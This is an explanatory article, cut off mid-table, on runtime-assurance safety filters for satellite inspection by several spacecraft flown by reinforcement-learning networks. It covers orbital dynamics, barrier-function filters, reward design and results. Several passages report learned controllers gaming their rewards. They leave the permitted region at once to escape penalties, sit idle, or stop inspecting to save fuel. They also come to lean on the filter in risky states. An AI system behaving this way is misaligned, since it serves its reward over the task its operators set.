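# Runtime assurance for satellite inspection by several learned spacecraft

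## The inspection task and the safety filter

Satellite inspection is the close examination of one spacecraft in orbit by another. Operators want it before they repair, refuel or remove a satellite, so they can find damage or choose a place to dock. When several spacecraft share the job, small maneuvering craft called deputies fly around a passive satellite, the chief, and must together inspect its surface while it is sunlit. Researchers have proposed steering each deputy with a neural network and placing a safety filter between the network and the thrusters. The filter checks each command and changes any that would break a safety limit. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

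*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs, 2024) simulates a typical version of the task. The chief is a sphere 10 meters in radius with 100 evenly spaced points on its surface. Each deputy has the mass of a 6U CubeSat, a standard small satellite about the size of a shoebox, and starts at rest 50 to 100 meters away. A point counts as inspected once it is inside any deputy's 20-degree field of view and any sunlight reaches it. Each point counts only once, and points on the side that matters most to the operator carry more weight.

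Other groups use different criteria for counting a point as inspected. Stephenson and Schaub, in *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics* (2025), use a chief only 1 meter in radius and require the deputy to come within 250 meters. Sunlight must also strike the point at less than 60 degrees from the perpendicular, which excludes grazing light.

### Why automate, and why not trust the network

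Close-range flying of this kind keeps ground teams busy. According to Stephenson and Schaub, these teams currently prepare command sequences in advance, upload them and monitor the result, and their workload grows with every spacecraft added. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, propose putting the human "on the loop" instead. The operator picks one of several trained networks before the mission, sets the limits inside the filter, and can override everything with scripted commands, but does not approve each maneuver.

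Spacecraft have flown close to other spacecraft without step-by-step human control, with mixed results. The 2005 DART mission was meant to show that a pre-programmed spacecraft could approach a cooperative satellite unaided, but after a series of faults it ran into its target. In 2007, Orbital Express completed autonomous approaches, captures and a visual fly-around of a demonstration satellite. Hobbs and colleagues regard the use of neural networks to control a vehicle's motion as one difference between their program and these earlier ones.

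Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* that a mistake near another satellite can damage equipment worth millions or billions of dollars. A neural network trained by trial and error can issue commands that nobody anticipated, and no test campaign covers every situation. Designers can penalize collisions during training, but this only makes them rarer. Stephenson and Schaub trained a single inspecting spacecraft with such a penalty, and without a filter it still collided in about 1 percent of 1,000 simulated trials.

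Proving in advance that the network is safe would be cleaner. For a two-dimensional docking problem, researchers at the Air Force Research Laboratory and Stanford University proved that the deputy would reach the chief from anywhere in a bounded starting region and would never arrive too fast. But their method works only for simple dynamics and networks with few inputs and outputs. One of the inspection networks that Dunlap and colleagues trained takes more than a hundred inputs at every step. This is why researchers are interested in leaving the network unproven and checking its outputs instead.

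### Motion around the chief

Hill's frame is the coordinate system in which researchers usually describe these flights. It travels with the chief. Its origin sits at the chief's center of mass, the x-axis points directly away from the Earth, the y-axis points the way the chief is moving, and the z-axis stands at right angles to both. If the chief's orbit is circular and the deputy stays close by, the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations give the deputy's acceleration to a good approximation:

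$$\ddot{x} = 3n^2x + 2n\dot{y} + \frac{F_x}{m}$$

$$\ddot{y} = -2n\dot{x} + \frac{F_y}{m}$$

$$\ddot{z} = -n^2z + \frac{F_z}{m}$$

One dot marks a velocity and two dots an acceleration. The mean motion $n$ is the angle through which the chief travels around the Earth each second. The last term in each line is the deputy's thrust $F$ divided by its mass $m$.

The remaining terms describe how a deputy moves with its engines off. The term $3n^2x$ pushes a deputy above the chief farther up and a deputy below it farther down, because gravity weakens with height and the rotation of the frame adds an outward push. The terms $2n\dot{y}$ and $-2n\dot{x}$ describe the Coriolis effect, the sideways deflection that appears in any rotating frame. A deputy that moves outward drifts backward, and one that moves forward drifts outward. The term $-n^2z$ pulls the deputy back toward the chief's orbital plane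 like a weak spring, so a deputy that leaves the plane oscillates across it once per orbit.

Both Dunlap studies use a deputy of 12 kilograms, a maximum thrust of 1 newton along each axis and a mean motion of 0.001027 radians per second. One orbit therefore lasts $2\pi/n$, or about 6,118 seconds (102 minutes). Full thrust along one axis accelerates the deputy by 0.083 meters per second squared, which changes its speed by 1 meter per second in 12 seconds. At 100 meters above the chief, the natural term $3n^2x$ is about 0.0003 meters per second squared, less than a two-hundredth of the acceleration from full thrust. But the natural terms act continuously, and a deputy left at rest at that height with its thrusters off will have fallen almost 3.8 kilometers behind after one orbit. Thrust can overcome the natural motion at any given moment, but doing so all the time wastes fuel, so a good inspection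 path relies mostly on the natural motion.

The deputies in this model share a list of inspected points, and some safety limits involve two deputies at once. Only these links make the problem harder than several single inspections run side by side, since no deputy's motion affects another's.

The 2023 study leaves out orientation and assumes that each deputy's sensor always points at the chief. In the later study, Dunlap and colleagues include orientation. Each deputy turns itself with reaction wheels (spinning masses inside the spacecraft), and the simulation also tracks its battery charge and the temperature of one component.

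Sunlight also makes the task depend on time. Hill's frame turns once per orbit, so the Earth stays in a constant direction. The Sun hardly moves against the stars in 102 minutes, so in the turning frame it appears to circle the chief once every 6,118 seconds, in the opposite direction to the orbit. Both Dunlap studies place the Sun in the orbital plane and write its direction as $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta, 0)$, with the angle $\theta$ changing at the rate $-n$. The chief keeps a constant orientation in the frame, so the lit half moves around its surface, and a deputy that waited on one side would see that side go dark.

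A spacecraft cannot inspect a point until the Sun lights it, however fast it flies. This is presumably why Dunlap and colleagues put the shortest possible inspection at just under 3,000 seconds, close to half an orbit. Lighting is often worse in real orbits, since the Sun can lie well outside the orbital plane. Stephenson and Schaub sampled many orbits and found that, in those near the boundary between day and night, one side of an Earth-pointing satellite may never face the Sun. They define success by the points that are lit at some time during the orbit.

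### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, here in a simulator. At each step the neural network receives a list of measurements, the observation, and outputs a command, the action. The simulator applies the action to the spacecraft and returns a number, the reward, which rises when a deputy sees new points and falls when it burns fuel. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. After a batch of simulated flights, the training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and this repeats millions of times. The Air Force and Colorado groups both use proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far one adjustment can move the policy from the version that gathered the data, because large jumps tend to undo earlier learning. Training takes place on the ground.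 On board, the spacecraft only has to evaluate the finished network, which needs little enough computation for the modest processors that fly in space.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance splits the control system into a primary controller and a safety filter. The primary controller, here the neural network, reads the spacecraft's state and requests a command, $u_{\text{des}}$. The filter takes the state and the requested command and sends a command, $u_{\text{act}}$, to the thrusters. If the request is safe, the two commands are identical. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) say the filter should keep the system inside its safety limits and, subject to that, stay as close to the request as possible.

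The filter does not depend on how the primary controller works. Engineers can retrain the network, or swap it for a human pilot, without verifying the filter again. They also have less to verify, because the filter does not have to complete the mission. However, the safety guarantee depends on the filter's model of the spacecraft, which never matches the real spacecraft exactly.

A safety filter has to keep the spacecraft inside the safe set, which contains the states from which the available thrust can keep it within the rules indefinitely. This set is smaller than the allowable set, which contains every state that breaks no stated rule at this moment. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference in their tutorial with a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the allowable set because it has not hit the wall, but it is outside the safe set because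 it cannot brake in time. Similarly, by the time a spacecraft reaches the edge of the allowable set, its thrusters may be too weak to keep it from crossing.

### The barrier condition

To enforce this, engineers describe the safe set with a barrier function $h$, a formula that takes the state and returns a number. The number is zero or positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The tutorial's simplest example is a vehicle moving in a straight line toward an obstacle. Suppose a deputy is at distance $d$ from the obstacle, closes on it at speed $v$, and can brake at up to $a$. It needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. It is safe as long as that distance is no more than $d$, which gives

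$$h = 2ad - v^2 \geq 0.$$

With the CubeSat's 0.083 meters per second squared and a closing speed of 1 meter per second, the stopping distance is 6 meters.

The filter must keep $h$ from going negative. A deputy on the edge of the safe set, where $h = 0$, will stay in the set if $h$ is steady or rising and leave it if $h$ is falling. The rate of change $\dot{h}$ must therefore be at least zero on the edge. This result goes back to the mathematician Mitio Nagumo in 1942.

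As a rule for a working filter this comes too late. The edge has no thickness, and a spacecraft that updates its commands at intervals could step straight across it. Engineers therefore apply a weaker rule everywhere in the safe set. Away from the edge $h$ may fall, but only at a limited rate, and the limit tightens as $h$ shrinks:

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h).$$

Here $\alpha$, the strengthening function, is any continuous, strictly increasing function of $h$ with $\alpha(0) = 0$. At the boundary, where $h = 0$, the rule reduces to Nagumo's condition.

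What makes this useful is that $\dot{h}$ depends on the command. In the example, if the thruster produces an acceleration $u$ toward the obstacle, then $\dot{h} = -2v(a+u)$. With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a constant, the rule becomes a ceiling on the thrust:

$$u \leq -a + \frac{\gamma h}{2v}.$$

The table shows the ceiling for a deputy closing at 1 meter per second, with $\gamma$ set at 0.05 per second for illustration and the natural motion ignored.

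| Distance to obstacle | Value of $h$ | What the filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 9 | any thrust up to the full 1 N forward |
| 30 m | 4 | at most 0.2 N forward |
| 18 m | 2 | braking of at least 0.4 N |
| 6 m | 0 | full braking, 1 N |

The designer chooses $\gamma$, which sets how early the filter intervenes and how sharply it brakes. With a larger value, the filter intervenes later and brakes more sharply.

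For a general spacecraft the state $\mathbf{x}$ changes as $\dot{\mathbf{x}} = f(\mathbf{x}) + g(\mathbf{x})u$, where $f$ is the natural motion and $g$ translates commands into acceleration. The same steps then lead to the barrier condition

$$\nabla h(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \big(f(\mathbf{x}) + g(\mathbf{x})u\big) + \alpha(h(\mathbf{x})) \geq 0,$$

in which $\nabla h$ measures how $h$ responds to small changes of the state. The filter knows the current state, so the only unknown is $u$, and $u$ enters linearly.

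### The optimizing filter

An optimizing filter, which the control literature calls an active set invariance filter (ASIF), looks for the command closest to the requested one that meets every barrier condition:

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u} \; \lVert u_{\text{des}} - u \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to each barrier condition and the thrust limits.}$$

This is a quadratic program because it minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints. Standard solvers quickly find a solution whenever one exists. With several deputies, $u$ holds the three thrusts of one deputy in a decentralized filter, or the thrusts of all deputies in a central filter. In the learned-deputy study, the network issues a new command every 10 seconds, and the filter solves its program once a second.

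The filter can guarantee safety only if two requirements are met. First, obeying the barrier conditions must keep the spacecraft in the safe set, which the derivation above shows. Second, every state in the safe set must have at least one command that satisfies all the barrier conditions. The second requirement is harder to meet because two constraints can each allow safe commands but have none in common. The Air Force program's filter handles 14 constraints, from collision to battery charge.

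Dunlap and colleagues handle conflicts between conditions by adding slack variables, which let the filter relax a condition but add a penalty to the quantity it minimizes. They set the penalty weight at $10^{12}$, high enough that the filter should relax a condition only when it cannot satisfy all of them. The two collision conditions have no slack variables, so the filter cannot relax them.

Some rules also need extra work before they fit the scheme. For example, if $h$ for a distance rule contains only position, its rate of change contains only velocity, so thrust does not appear in the condition. The designer can include velocity in $h$, as the stopping-distance formula does, or use high-order barrier functions, which means differentiating again until the command appears. Limits on where a sensor may point need the second method.

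### The switching filter

A switching filter, an older and cruder design, passes the requested command through unchanged until it predicts a safety violation, then hands control to a trusted backup controller. A common version simulates one step under the requested command, followed by the backup maneuver. If the whole path stays in the allowable set and ends in a state that the backup can hold indefinitely, the filter allows the command. Otherwise the backup takes over. The network regains control as soon as the danger has passed if the filter is unlatched, or once some separate condition is met if it is latched.

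Switching filters already save lives. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with a system that predicts collisions with the ground. In May 2016 the primary controller, a student pilot, lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues ran both kinds of filter on the same simulated problem, a point mass whose primary controller commands full acceleration toward a wall. The switching filter let the acceleration continue and then jumped to full braking. The optimizing filter reduced the acceleration gradually and stayed slightly farther from the edge of the safe set, because of the $\alpha$ term. Abrupt switching can wear out thrusters, especially when a filter flips back and forth near a limit, which engineers call chatter. A small correction also disrupts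 a network's inspection less than a complete override does.

The optimizing filter is smoother but takes more computation and requires derivatives of every barrier function. It needs no backup controller if the designer can write the safe set as a formula. The Air Force group uses it for nearly all its limits and keeps a switching filter for the few that do not fit the barrier form, mainly the limit on total fuel.

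### How the work developed

In 2022 Michael Hibbard, Ufuk Topcu and Kerianne Hobbs published an optimizing filter for multi-agent space systems with coupled dynamics. Much of the later work came from Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space (STARS), a three-year Air Force Research Laboratory program that developed neural-network control, runtime assurance and operator interfaces for a hypothetical inspection mission. In 2023 Dunlap and colleagues expanded the 2022 list of limits and applied it to several deputies, using conventional rather than learned controllers. The same year, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection using Illumination*, van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues trained a network to steer a single deputy around a sunlit chief. Dunlap and colleagues combined learned control with the filter in a study presented in January 2025, in which several deputies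 train and fly with the filter switched on. Later in 2025 Stephenson and Schaub, at the University of Colorado, replaced continuous thrust with short burns separated by long drifts, and built a filter that checks each burn before the spacecraft makes it.

Work on the task continues. In *Simulation Based Reward Function Validation for Multi-Agent On Orbit Inspection*, Quinn, Gopu and colleagues (2026) base the reward on how well the target can be reconstructed in three dimensions from the images, and let the deputies decide when to take them. *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) cites the 2023 constraint study.

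## How several deputies learn to share the inspection

In their 2024 study, Dunlap and colleagues control three deputies with identical copies of one neural network and don't assign any deputy its own part of the chief. Any division of labor has to come from the reward and from what each deputy can observe about the others.

### Scoring an inspection

At the start of each simulated flight, the simulator picks a random direction, called the priority vector, and weights each of the chief's 100 points by its angle from that direction. The weights add up to 1, so the average point is worth 0.01. A point counts as inspected when it is lit and inside a deputy's 20-degree field of view, and it counts only once. In the model, nothing blocks the Sun, not even the Earth. The inspection succeeds when the weights of the inspected points add up to at least 0.95.

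No deputy can reach that score from one place. At 60 meters from the chief's center, only about 42 of the 100 points are on the side facing the deputy, and at 100 meters only 45. A deputy closer than about 58 meters cannot fit that whole side into its field of view. Some of the points in view will usually be dark as well.

A flight ends when the team's score reaches 0.95 or after two orbits (12,236 seconds). If the team reaches 0.95, the simulator computes where each deputy would drift over the next orbit with its thrusters off, and the flight counts as a failure if any would hit the chief. The filter is meant to keep deputies from colliding, straying too far or running out of battery, but a deputy that does any of these drops out while the others continue.

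The simulator also randomizes the starting positions, the orientations, the direction of the Sun and the state of each battery, so the network cannot succeed by memorizing one good path.

### What the reward pays for

Every 10 seconds each deputy receives a reward made up of five terms.

| Term | Amount | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| New points | +1.0 × the weight of the points this deputy has just inspected | Finding surface that no deputy has covered |
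| Fuel | −0.1 × delta-v, in meters per second | Drifting where possible |
| Turning | −0.1 × total torque, in newton-meters | Holding a steady orientation |
| Pointing | up to +0.0005 | Keeping the sensor on the chief |
| Unsafe finish | −1.0 | Ending on a path that will not drift into the chief |

The coefficients set the relative weight of coverage and fuel in the reward. Each meter per second of delta-v subtracts 0.1, as much as ten average points add. Full thrust along one axis for a single 10-second step changes the speed by 0.83 meters per second and subtracts 0.083. A burn therefore increases the total reward only if it brings a good deal of new surface into view.

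The pointing term is tiny, but it gives the network something to learn from before it has found any points. If $\varphi$ is the angle between the sensor's axis and the direction to the chief, the term is

$$0.0005\, e^{-(1-\cos\varphi)/0.15}$$

for angles up to 90 degrees, and zero beyond that. At 30 degrees off target it has already dropped to about 41 percent of its maximum. Turning is cheap by comparison. Even maximum torque about all three axes costs only 0.0003 per step, less than a well-pointed deputy earns.

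The reward encourages cooperation only through its first term, which gives each deputy the weight of the points it inspects itself and nothing for points its teammates find. A deputy therefore earns much more by going to a side of the chief that nobody has covered than by following a teammate around. The reward has no term for helping other deputies or keeping clear of them, and no penalty when the filter has to change a command.

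### One network for every deputy

During training, the algorithm uses the pooled experience of all three deputies to adjust a single network, so each simulated flight yields three streams of data. In flight, each deputy carries its own copy of the network, so an operator who adds a fourth spacecraft only has to make another copy.

The deputies fly differently even though their networks are identical, because each network receives its own deputy's observations. In the final tests the networks responded deterministically, so two deputies with exactly the same observations would have requested the same thrust, but their different starting points normally prevent this.

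The first 22 numbers in a deputy's observation give its own position, velocity, rotation, battery charge and temperature, along with the directions of the Sun and the high-priority side. The last three of these numbers point toward the nearest cluster of uninspected points, identified by a standard grouping method called k-means. None of the 22 describes the other deputies directly, but because the team keeps a common list of inspected points, the direction to the cluster presumably contains some information about where a deputy's teammates have already been.

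The simulator converts all directions into the deputy's body frame, a set of axes that turns with the spacecraft. "Chief ahead and slightly left" is easier to act on than a position in Hill's frame plus an orientation. *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues, 2024) reports that this conversion greatly improved the performance of a single deputy trained on nearly the same task. Without it, the network, which had only two hidden layers, would have had to learn the geometry of rotation before it could learn to inspect.

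### Observing a changing number of teammates

A neural network of this kind has a fixed number of inputs. If each teammate took up six of them, three for position and three for velocity, a network trained in a team of three would have no inputs for a fourth deputy. Engineers would have to train a new network for every team size.

Dunlap and colleagues avoid this by dividing the space around each deputy into a fixed number of regions and reporting one number per region. They compare the idea to lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, although the simulation does not model lasers. They tried dividing the space into 8 octants, separated by the axes of the body frame, and into 100 directions spread evenly over a sphere, each covering a patch roughly 23 degrees across. For each division, they tried two kinds of number: a count of the deputies in the region, and the distance to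 the nearest one divided by 800 meters. An empty region is assigned zero. Each deputy has 30 inputs in total with the octants and 122 with the 100 directions.

Suppose deputy A starts with one teammate, B, 60 meters away at (40, 40, 20) in A's body frame. A third deputy, C, then joins at (−80, 80, 40), 120 meters from A, and a fourth, D, joins at (10, 40, 80), 90 meters from A. With octants, A observes the following.

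| Deputies in the team | Octant containing B: count | Octant containing B: distance | Octant containing C: count | Octant containing C: distance | Other six octants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D | 2 | 0.075 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 |

The number of inputs never changes. But D is in the same octant as B and farther away, so its arrival doesn't change the distance readings. It does change the counts, though they would be the same whether D were 10 or 500 meters away. With 100 directions, B and D fall into separate regions because they are about 48 degrees apart as seen from A. A would then have nonzero distances of 0.075 for B, 0.15 for C and 0.1125 for D.

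The distance reading for a very close deputy, the most urgent case, is almost the same as for an empty region. A deputy 400 meters away reads 0.5, while one 16 meters away reads 0.02. The observation also leaves out the neighbors' velocities. The filter does not rely on these readings because the study gives it the exact position and velocity of every deputy.

### Results with one to five deputies

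The study compares the four kinds of observation with two simpler set-ups. In the baseline, three deputies train together without any direct information about each other. In the single-agent set-up, one deputy trains alone, and three copies of its network then fly together. Stephenson and Schaub also tried both copied and jointly trained networks for deputies that manoeuvre with short burns.

Dunlap and colleagues trained each set-up ten times with different random seeds, because chance strongly affects what a network learns. Each run lasted 10 million steps, with the filter on throughout. They report interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results so that a few unusually good or bad runs do not skew the average.

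All set-ups learned to finish the inspection early in training, and most settled at 4,000 to 5,000 seconds per inspection. The networks with few inputs earned more reward at first. The network that received distances in 100 directions took longer to learn but eventually earned the highest reward and finished the inspection fastest. Distances in octants ranked second and counts in 100 directions third. Counts in octants did worst, below even the set-ups with no information about teammates. Knowing only which eighth of the sky a teammate is in apparently doesn't help a deputy much in deciding where to go.

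The authors then tested every network in teams of one to five.

| Information about teammates | Success: one deputy | Success: two deputies | Success: three to five deputies | Total delta-v as the team grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest distance, 100 directions | Below 100% | 100% | 100% | Stays low |
| Nearest distance, 8 octants | Below 100% | Below 100% | 100% | Low from three deputies up |
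| Count, 100 directions | Below 100% | 100% | 100% | Rises |
| Count, 8 octants | Below 100% | 100% | 100% | Rises |
| None, trained as a team | Below 100% | Below 100% | 100% | Rises |
| None, trained alone | About 90% | 100% | 100% | Rises |

With three or more deputies, every set-up completed the inspection every time, even the one that used copies of a network trained without teammates. Deputies therefore do not need to observe each other to complete this task, but doing so makes them more efficient. Hobbs and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier experiments from the STARS program, where networks did not need additional sensors to find all the points, but those that had them used less fuel and learned faster.

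The fuel figures give the total delta-v of the whole team. If every deputy flew as before, the total would rise with each new spacecraft, so a rising total does not mean that the deputies get in each other's way. A flat total is more impressive, because it means that each deputy uses less fuel when more of them share the work. In one sample flight with three deputies using distances in 100 directions, each deputy used less than 2 meters per second of delta-v, and the team finished in just under 3,500 seconds. Some of the deputies flew similar paths, so they did not divide the chief neatly into thirds.

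Inspection is hardest for a single deputy, which has to cover every side itself before time runs out. The networks trained in teams had also never been trained with all their teammate readings at zero, but even the network trained alone had a success rate of 90 percent, which suggests that the task itself is difficult for one spacecraft. In the earlier single-deputy study, typical scores were above 0.95, but that deputy had a 60-degree field of view, and its reward penalized fuel use only a fifth as much. Van Wijk and colleagues reported that their single deputy typically inspected 98.82 percent of the points, but this figure measures coverage and cannot be compared directly with a success rate.

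Training choices unrelated to teammates can also change fuel use. Pilone and Bucchioni (2026), in *An intelligent satellite must do nothing well*, trained a single inspector with the same learning algorithm and could not get its fuel use below 8 to 12 meters per second per inspection. Even with an explicit option to coast, it coasted less than 1 percent of the time. A burn brings new surface into view within a few steps, while the benefit of drifting builds up over much of an orbit. When they extended the period over which training credits an action for later rewards to one full orbit, fuel use roughly halved, to under 6 meters per second.

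### How much safety the network learned

All the multi-deputy results describe a network and a filter working together. Dunlap and colleagues report success, reward, delta-v, torque and time, but they do not report any flights with the filter off or how often the filter changed a command. The results therefore cannot show whether the training produced a network that keeps well clear of the other deputies or one that heads straight for them until the filter changes its commands, since both could reach 100 percent success.

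In the single-deputy study, Dunlap and colleagues explain that the algorithm learns from the network's original command, even if the filter replaced it. Suppose the network commands a thrust toward the chief, the filter changes it to braking, and the deputy then inspects some new points. Training credits the reward for those points to the dangerous command. Unless something in the reward discourages such commands, training does little to reduce them.

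In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested for this kind of dependence by training 880 agents with different filters, learning algorithms and ways of connecting the two, then evaluating them with the filter on and off. They concluded that training with a filter always carries a risk of dependence. Hobbs and colleagues similarly conclude from the STARS program that a filter can guide an agent toward safe behavior, but that the agent will come to rely on the filter in risky states unless the reward reinforces safe behavior, for example by penalizing every intervention. The multi-deputy reward does not penalize interventions.

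The type of filter may also affect learning. Hamilton and colleagues found that switching filters with a safe set written out in advance helped learning most. The multi-deputy study used an optimizing filter, whose small corrections may be harder for a network to detect than a complete replacement of its action.

The single-deputy study has the closest comparison of training with and without a filter. Each version trained ten times for 5 million steps and then flew the same 100 test cases.

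| Measure | Trained and tested without filter | Trained and tested with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Delta-v | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time steps that broke any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time steps too close to the chief | 0.14% | 0% |

The network trained without a filter was fairly safe, partly because its reward penalized crashes. Most of its violations were of a speed limit that tightens near the chief. The filter removed nearly all violations, but fuel use rose by almost half. The filter also helped early in training, because it prevented crashes and other failures that would have ended flights before the network had learned anything. Each version flew only under the conditions in which it had trained, so the filter-trained network was never tested without its filter. This study, too, therefore leaves open whether such a network depends on its filter.

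A broader review of 203 papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), also notes that the performance reported for systems with both learned and conventional parts is that of the complete system, and that most of the evidence comes from simulation.

### Planning by waypoints

Earlier work on learned teams split the problem in two. A high-level planner chooses each deputy's next waypoint from a fixed set of positions around the chief, and a low-level controller flies the deputy there. The planner makes far fewer decisions than a network that commands thrust every 10 seconds, so it is easier to train.

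*Stability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Inspection* (Lei, Lippay and colleagues, 2025) tested a planner of this kind that members of the group had introduced in 2022. The planner sends three deputies to 20 waypoints on an ellipsoid around the chief. A single central network, unlike the copied networks described above, chooses the next waypoint for all three deputies. It receives only each deputy's current waypoint and a list of which waypoints the team has visited. The team shares one reward, which is always negative, with penalties for distance traveled, for returning to a visited waypoint and for sending two deputies to the same waypoint. The last penalty discourages wasted effort and likely collisions.

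The inspection is complete when the deputies have visited every waypoint. They completed it in all 50 simulated trials under the linear equations of motion, taking about 1,106 seconds on average. That is much less than the half-orbit the sunlit task requires, but visiting a waypoint involves no wait for sunlight. The inspection also used about 383 meters per second of delta-v, compared with less than 6 for the three deputies in Dunlap's sample flight. Lei and colleagues had not trained either controller to save fuel, and their deputies flew much longer distances.

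They then put a filter underneath the finished system. It required deputies to stay at least 50 meters apart and limited their speed to 3 meters per second. The new simulation also included the effect of the Earth's slightly flattened shape. The deputies again reached all 20 waypoints but took 1,720 seconds, 56 percent longer than before, and sometimes visited a waypoint twice. In a further test, a laboratory drone stood in for one of the three deputies, and the inspection took 1,485 seconds. The filter repeatedly enforced the speed limit but never had to enforce the minimum distance.

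Each of the two filtered tests was run only once, and several conditions had changed together, so the tests don't show that the filter alone caused the delay. The speed limit probably explains much of it, though, because the controller had learned to fly faster than the filter allowed. The distances and times in the unfiltered trials give an average speed of about 3.2 meters per second per deputy, which is already above the limit.

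Counting visits to a fixed list of waypoints is also an indirect way to measure inspection. *Exposure-Based Multi-Agent Inspection of a Tumbling Target Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Aurand, Cutlip and colleagues, 2023) kept the waypoints but rewarded the deputies for what they could see from them. The target, a model of NASA's Aura satellite with 9,514 surface points, could hold still or tumble in several ways. Three deputies moved among 20 viewpoints on a sphere 200 meters in radius and took an image on each arrival. When the target tumbled, a deputy could sometimes see new surface by staying where it was.

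These deputies knew each other's positions and velocities but did not share their images or a list of what they had seen. Each had its own policy, with a form of memory that let it use its earlier observations. According to Aurand and colleagues, the deputies still learned to coordinate and together inspected more than 90 percent of the tumbling target.

The reward for inspecting new points was initially based on their number as a fraction of all points. Late in an inspection, when few points remained, the deputies stopped looking to save fuel. The revised reward used new points as a fraction of those still unseen, so that the last few would remain worth finding.

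To keep the problem simple, Aurand and colleagues set no hard limit on collisions or fuel during training. Collisions were a known weakness of planning by waypoints. Hobbs and colleagues report that, in the work with three deputies and 20 fixed points, a collision was practically guaranteed when two waypoints were less than 250 meters apart and the deputies' paths were likely to cross. Longer paths left more room to learn avoidance but required more flying. Closely spaced waypoints are hard to avoid near a small target, because any arrangement of 20 points on a sphere 200 meters in radius puts at least two within about 160 meters of each other.

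A planner that uses waypoints can also work from the wrong position. In one of their single-inspector tests, Pilone and Bucchioni let the spacecraft drift away from its viewpoint while its planner still recorded it as being there. The planner then calculated the next transfer from that recorded position, and the spacecraft entered the forbidden zone around the target in 32.5 percent of flights. With a barrier-function filter underneath the planner, they counted no entries in 2,000 flights. Aurand, Pang and colleagues (2025) raise a milder objection in *Assessing Autonomous Inspection Regimes*, which is that the best place to fly may not be on the list of waypoints.

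### Training each deputy separately

In their 2026 study, Quinn and colleagues drop the fixed list. A high-level network on each of three spacecraft can choose any target position, decide when to take an image and end the inspection. A low-level network flies the spacecraft to the chosen position. The spacecraft fly together during training, and each receives the positions and velocities of the others. But each learns separately, with its learning algorithm treating the other two as part of the environment, and no central network evaluates or coordinates their actions.

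Learning is harder because each spacecraft's surroundings keep changing as its teammates learn. The networks also only fit a team of three, since each additional spacecraft would add six inputs. The high-level network receives the positions of the team's last 100 images, so unlike Aurand's deputies, it has a record of what the others have photographed.

Each image gets a score between 0 and 1 for its distance from the target, angle from other images and lighting, with a deduction if the spacecraft casts its own shadow on the target. The scores are multiplied, so one serious flaw makes an image nearly worthless. An image too similar to an earlier one lowers the value of both, so a spacecraft can lose reward by photographing what a teammate has already covered.

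Quinn and colleagues base half of each spacecraft's image reward on its own images and half on those of the whole team. They found this mixture essential because it encouraged teamwork while preventing a spacecraft from sitting idle and collecting reward for the others' work. Dunlap's deputies earn rewards individually for the points they inspect, and they cooperate only because each point earns a reward once.

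Training was still difficult. The spacecraft often learned to leave the permitted region at once, which ended the flight and its penalties, or to do nothing at all. Training had to start with almost no fuel penalty and a bonus for staying in the region. The penalty was then slowly raised and the bonus removed. The final behavior was sensitive to small changes. With a fuel-penalty weight of 3, the paths looked random, while at 4 they became much more efficient. As the weight rose further, the spacecraft soon stopped maneuvering and only drifted.

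Quinn and colleagues checked whether the images were useful by reproducing the flights in a photorealistic simulator and building three-dimensional models from the pictures. One program reconstructed some parts of the satellite cleanly and left out others. Another produced a fuzzier but more complete model, still missing part of the satellite's main body. Coverage scores like Dunlap's cannot reveal such gaps because they count a point as inspected after a single sighting.

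This system has no filter. Its only protection against collisions is a large penalty in the low-level reward whenever a spacecraft comes within 25 meters of another or of the target. The study does not report how often spacecraft came that close after training. Quinn and colleagues suggest replacing the low-level network with a conventional controller that plans ahead and avoids collisions, and they call safety assurance crucial before learned control can be used this close to other spacecraft.

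## Turning safety rules into limits a filter can enforce

A safety filter needs each rule written as a formula that the available thrust can keep true, and the obvious formula often fails this test. Suppose the centers of a deputy and the chief must stay at least 10 meters apart, and the deputy is 11 meters away and closing at 1 meter per second. The deputy still satisfies the rule, but it needs about 6.4 meters to stop and has only 1. Even with full braking, it will cross the 10-meter limit at about 0.9 meters per second.

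For separation, this deputy is in the allowable set but outside the safe set. The designer therefore has to replace the separation rule with a stricter one that limits speed as well as distance, so that the deputy reaches the limit while it can still stop. Some other rules can go into the filter unchanged.

### The 2023 list

In their 2023 study, Dunlap and colleagues write the rules for inspection as twelve formulas. Eight apply to one deputy at a time, three apply to pairs of deputies, and the last is a cap on total fuel, which the optimizing filter does not enforce.

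| Rule | Value | Form in the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Stay clear of the chief | 10 m between centers | Braking distance |
| Fly slower near the chief | 0.2 m/s, plus 0.0021 m/s per meter of distance | Unchanged |
| Keep the sensor off the Sun | At least 30° away | Braking distance |
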